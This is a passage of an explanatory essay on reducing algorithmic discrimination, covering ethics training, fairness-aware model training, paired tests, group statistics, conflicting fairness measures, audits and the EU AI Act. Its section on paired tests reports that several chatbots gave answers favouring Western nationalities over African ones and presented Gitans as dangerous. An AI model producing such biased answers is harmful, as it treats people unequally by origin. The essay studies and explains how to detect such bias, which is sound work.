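Jean's remedies apply from the education of an algorithm's designers through to its use. She wants designers to study ethics and more varied teams to build the technology. She also wants companies to follow good practice, test their algorithms before release and calculate explanations of how they work, and she wants laws that require them to do so.

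### Training and diverse teams

Jean told de Maupeou that designers lack training in ethics and that she received her own late, at 27. That training led her to turn down a project that used almost personal data about customers and to refuse to work on autonomous weapons.

This kind of training helps designers with choices they can see, but a developer about to require five years of unbroken employment needs more specific knowledge. In a 2020 report that continued the work of Télécom Paris, the French think tank Institut Montaigne proposed lessons on how to collect data that reflect the people an algorithm will affect, what fairness can mean, and how proxies work.

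No course will stop a company that wants to discriminate. In the Alsace case that Boursorama reported, if the former employees are right, the people who built the software already knew whom it would reject. The company disputes their account.

Jean argues for diverse teams because people notice different things. She said in the ESCP podcast that technologies have to be built "for everyone, by everyone". A colleague who had taken maternity leave might well have questioned the five-year rule. But women hold only 24% of technology jobs worldwide, according to ESCP. Jean suggested changes to The Agility Effect, such as encouraging girls in science from an early age, but these will take decades. Even a very mixed team could miss a skew that nobody experiences directly, like the one in the algorithm that bought the cheapest views for job advertisements. Jean gives no figures for how much either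 remedy reduces bias.

### Development practice

Jean calls for good development practice without saying much about what it involves. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) give more detail in *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*, a discussion paper for the French banking supervisor ACPR. They want a company's board to set a policy on fairness, as it does on risk, and developers to examine the data group by group before training. The banks and insurers that took part in the supervisor's 2025 workshops were probably among the most advanced on the subject, but even their work on fairness was recent and sparse.

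A team that finds a gap can check where it arose by comparing the model's predictions with the records. Suppose 10% of women and 8% of men in a lender's records failed to repay, but the model predicts 14% and 8%. Training has widened the gap from two points to six, so the team should change how it trains the model. If the model predicts 10% and 8%, the team should look at the data instead.

There are several ways to correct a gap. The team can give some records more weight before training, or it can change what the computer minimises during training, for example to

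$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}.$$

The larger the team makes $\lambda$, the more weight the training gives to narrowing the gap relative to reducing error. A company that bought its model from a supplier can still adjust the cutoffs afterwards. But with separate cutoffs for men and women, two people with the same score may get different answers because of their sex, which may itself be unlawful. Any correction can also worsen bias between other groups. For example, narrowing a gap between the sexes sometimes widens one between age groups.

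### Tests before release

The practical point of Jean's comparison with medicines is that algorithms need testing, because understanding how one works does not guarantee that it is free of bias. Institut Montaigne had already made this point in 2020.

Jean told BNP Paribas Personal Finance that researchers traditionally tested medicines only on men, and that women suffered the consequences. She did not connect this with algorithms, but a company that tests its software mostly on men could make the same mistake. A lender also has to keep testing its model after launch because, unlike a pill after approval, the model changes when the lender retrains it, and the lender attracts new customers.

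Testing for discrimination also requires data on who belongs to which group. European data protection law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data but restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. Institut Montaigne suggested letting companies collect such data from a sample of users, solely to measure bias and perhaps through an outside body.

### Paired tests

A paired test changes one attribute, keeps everything else the same and compares the answers. Researchers first used this method to test people. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 American car dealerships. The testers were similar in age, education and dress, and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men. Bertrand and Mullainathan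 (2004) sent employers pairs of CVs that differed only in the name. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview, as large an effect as eight extra years of experience.

In August 2026 French journalists tried the method on chatbots. A comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, had typed into Google that she was alone with an Italian, and the AI summary included advice to enjoy the Italian charm but listen to her intuition. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave emergency numbers to call if she felt in danger. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, extended the test to three chatbots and more groups. All three chatbots favoured, to varying degrees, the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, and presented Gitans, a Romani people, as dangerous.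 Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, repeated the experiment with several models and origins for the news site Numerama.

Only the nationality changed between the two questions, but the difference in the answers could still be due to chance, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a chatbot gives the police number in 30% of its answers, whatever the nationality. A single pair of answers will show the number for the Algerian and not for the Italian about one time in five, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Saliou's results are harder to attribute to chance than the comedian's two searches, because all three chatbots differed in the same direction. A company testing its own chatbot should ask each question many times and compare how often the warning appears.

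Testing should also vary the wording of questions. Chhun and colleagues explain that the training that makes chatbots polite mostly changes their visible answers and leaves the underlying associations largely intact. Bias can therefore reappear when a question is long, indirect or in several languages.

Paired tests have a serious weakness because they can miss bias that works through characteristics both applicants share. The CV experiment gave both applicants in a pair the same kind of address, so it could not detect employers who reject people from mostly Black neighbourhoods. The problem can be worse with an algorithm. At the invented bank that relied on part-time work, changing an applicant from a man to a woman would not change the result, so the bank would pass the test even though the gap between men and women remained.

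### One lender, two verdicts

Comparing results for whole groups avoids that blind spot, but the verdict then depends on which comparison is used. For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers and gives a high credit limit to 600 of the men and 450 of the women. The rates are 60% for men and 45% for women, a ratio of 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the lender fails this test.

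The lender answers that it goes by income. Among customers with high incomes, 75% of each sex get the high limit, and among those with low incomes, 25% of each sex do. But 700 of the men have high incomes, against 400 of the women:

$$\text{men: } 0.75 \times 700 + 0.25 \times 300 = 600$$

$$\text{women: } 0.75 \times 400 + 0.25 \times 600 = 450$$

The same 2,000 decisions fail a test of equal outcomes but pass a test of equal treatment for people with the same income. The Apple Card inquiry's main finding was of the second kind, because it concerned women and men with similar credit characteristics.

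European law lets a lender treat people differently on objective grounds relevant to the decision, and Chhun and colleagues conclude that it does not seem to require equal approval rates in finance. The lender therefore has a reasonable defence if income predicts repayment well enough to justify so large a difference. A critic could still object that women's lower incomes partly reflect discrimination by employers, which the lender passes on.

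The ratio of 0.75 is also only an estimate, because another 2,000 customers would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the likely range. The method behind it produces ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. For this lender the interval is

$$0.75 \times e^{\pm 1.96 s}, \quad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{450} - \tfrac{1}{1000} + \tfrac{1}{600} - \tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.043,$$

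or roughly 0.69 to 0.82. It excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between men and women. But it includes 0.8, so the lender may not really be below the four-fifths line. With ten times as many customers and the same rates, the interval would shrink to 0.73 to 0.77 and settle the matter.

Small groups make testing for bias harder. A model may treat women fairly overall and women under 25 badly, so Chhun and colleagues encourage lenders to combine characteristics such as sex and age. But a lender that tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if its model is perfectly fair. A test on a very small group may also miss a real gap because it can detect only very large ones. The paper therefore recommends stating the smallest gap that each test could have detected.

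The paper also finds no scientific basis for the figure of 0.8. If a lender approves 95% of men and 77% of women, the ratio is 0.81 and the lender passes, although it refuses women more than four times as often.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Some measures of fairness also take account of who repays. Chhun and colleagues imagine 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would. They then impose a different idea of fairness on the lender each time:

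| What the lender makes equal | Applicants approved (A / B) | Good payers approved (A / B) | Approved applicants who repay (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60% / 60% | 75% / 100% | 100% / 83% |
| Error rates | 74% / 50% | 90% / 90% | 97% / 90% |
| Reliability of approvals and refusals | 80% / 40% | 95% / 76% | 95% / 95% |

Each row achieves one kind of equality and loses the others. To see why, let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, $t$ the share of those good payers whom the lender approves, and $f$ the share of the bad payers it approves. Then

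$$\text{share of approved applicants who repay} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

In the middle row the lender has made $t$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1 for both groups. But $p$ is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the formula gives 97% and 90%. As long as $p$ differs, the lender can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its decisions unless the model makes no mistakes.

This conflict explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

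A lender must therefore decide which mistakes matter more. Equal error rates protect good payers in the poorer group from refusal, while equal reliability gives more weight to avoiding loans that people cannot repay. The law gives lenders limited guidance. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, three members of an organisation that reviews algorithms say it is unclear when a company is justified in using a proxy, and that many questions remain about how to choose a measure of fairness.

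### Explainability calculations

When a test reveals a gap, explainability calculations can help find its cause. Jean told Preligens (2021), a French defence software company, that developers can apply them to the data before training, to the algorithm during training, or to the finished algorithm. She hopes this will let companies anticipate discrimination, even if they only partly understand their algorithm's logic.

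Before training, a bank can calculate how well its permitted variables predict a customer's sex. If the $R^2$ is high, most of an old gap between men and women is likely to remain. After training, the invented lender that bases its decisions on income could use the model to calculate that moving a customer from a low to a high income raises the chance of a high credit limit from 25% to 75%.

That calculation identifies income as the reason fewer women get high limits, but it can't show whether that reason is good enough. A simple model that approximates a complicated one may also be wrong about the same unusual customers whom the complicated one disadvantages.

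### Audits

In her interviews with de Maupeou and Preligens, Jean talks about tests and explainability rather than audits. She comes closest to discussing audits when she says "You can't regulate an algorithm", because often nobody can fully evaluate it. She says the law can instead regulate how people develop, test and use it. If she is right, an audit can find bias but can't prove that there is none. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan similarly warn against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness.

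*Auditing AI* (2026), a short book by eleven authors, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic assessment of the main claims, expectations or standards that concern an AI system. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book, recounts the book's early example of Sabre, the flight booking system that American Airlines launched in the 1960s. Rival airlines noticed that customers often could not book their flights and demanded an audit. American Airlines had thought it normal to promote its own seats. Regulators eventually required a common system with published rules. The rivals did not need to see the code to raise the alarm, and outside auditors can often work the same way, by collecting evidence of how a system behaves.

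The book's Facebook case is less encouraging. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. The company repeatedly said it had solved the problem, but journalists and researchers auditing its advertising system kept finding new evidence of discrimination. In 2022 Facebook settled with the US Justice Department for $115,000, removed the feature responsible and accepted regular independent audits. The book presents such cases as proof of what audits can achieve. Guillaud is more pessimistic. He concludes that audits are difficult and slow, and that the companies they expose are barely punished, though he knows of nothing better. He also fears that audits will become the only form of regulation and lose their effectiveness.

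The Facebook case supports both readings. Without the audits, the public would have had to rely on the company's own account, but only a government lawsuit made the company change.

A company's own auditors can see more than outsiders, but they may get involved too late. *L'auditeur interne et les algorithmes d'IA* (2021), published by the French internal auditors' institute (IFACI), warns that one-off inspections can hardly give robust assurance about learning algorithms, and urges auditors to join projects from the start. But auditors who do so may end up judging a design they advised on.

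Auditors also have to examine any handwritten rules used alongside the learned model. In *Audit de biais algorithmiques*, Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial (2025) examine the collection of unpaid phone bills. An operator may have several million unpaid accounts a year, worth more than 100 million euros. It decides how to pursue each customer by combining risk scores with handwritten rules, such as rules for people who have missed payments before. An auditor who tested only the scores would miss any bias in the rules.

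### Rules, bans and slowdowns

Jean once thought that companies might gain customers by behaving ethically. She told de Maupeou that this did not happen and that self-regulation failed. Researchers and engineers around her now want rules, and she thinks some companies ask for them sincerely. She takes the GDPR, the European data protection law, as a model because it protects personal data while allowing companies to use them.

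Jean opposes bans on principle because the same technique can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. Facial recognition in the street could lead to mass surveillance, for example, but at customs it only checks that travellers match their passports.

Jean also rejects a general slowdown, which she fears would leave France behind and deprive people of useful inventions. She thinks compulsory tests would not slow progress, because companies would save the time they now spend repairing errors after a scandal. That is plausible for errors that a test can catch with little effort. But Jean also says that technology is getting further ahead of the law, which is the best argument for a slowdown.

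Jean's objection to predicting crimes and offenders is the hardest to address with better testing. If an algorithm sends more police to a district, they will record more crime there, and the algorithm will seem accurate to a company that tests it against those records. Her other concern, that a judge can't in practice confirm or reject the output, applies to human oversight in general. Chhun and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much, so their approval can become a formality.

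The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly takes the approach Jean prefers. It bans a short list of uses and imposes duties on others classed as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. Since February 2025 it has banned predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasting where crimes will happen.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It also lets them use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. It does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use, and the European technical standards that should add detail are late.

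The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a reform called the Digital Omnibus, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and recruitment. Chhun and colleagues still described the Omnibus as a draft in July 2026, so whether Article 10 binds a lender in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal. The bans apply regardless, as do the documentation duties for makers of new general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Ordinary discrimination law applies to algorithms in every risk class.
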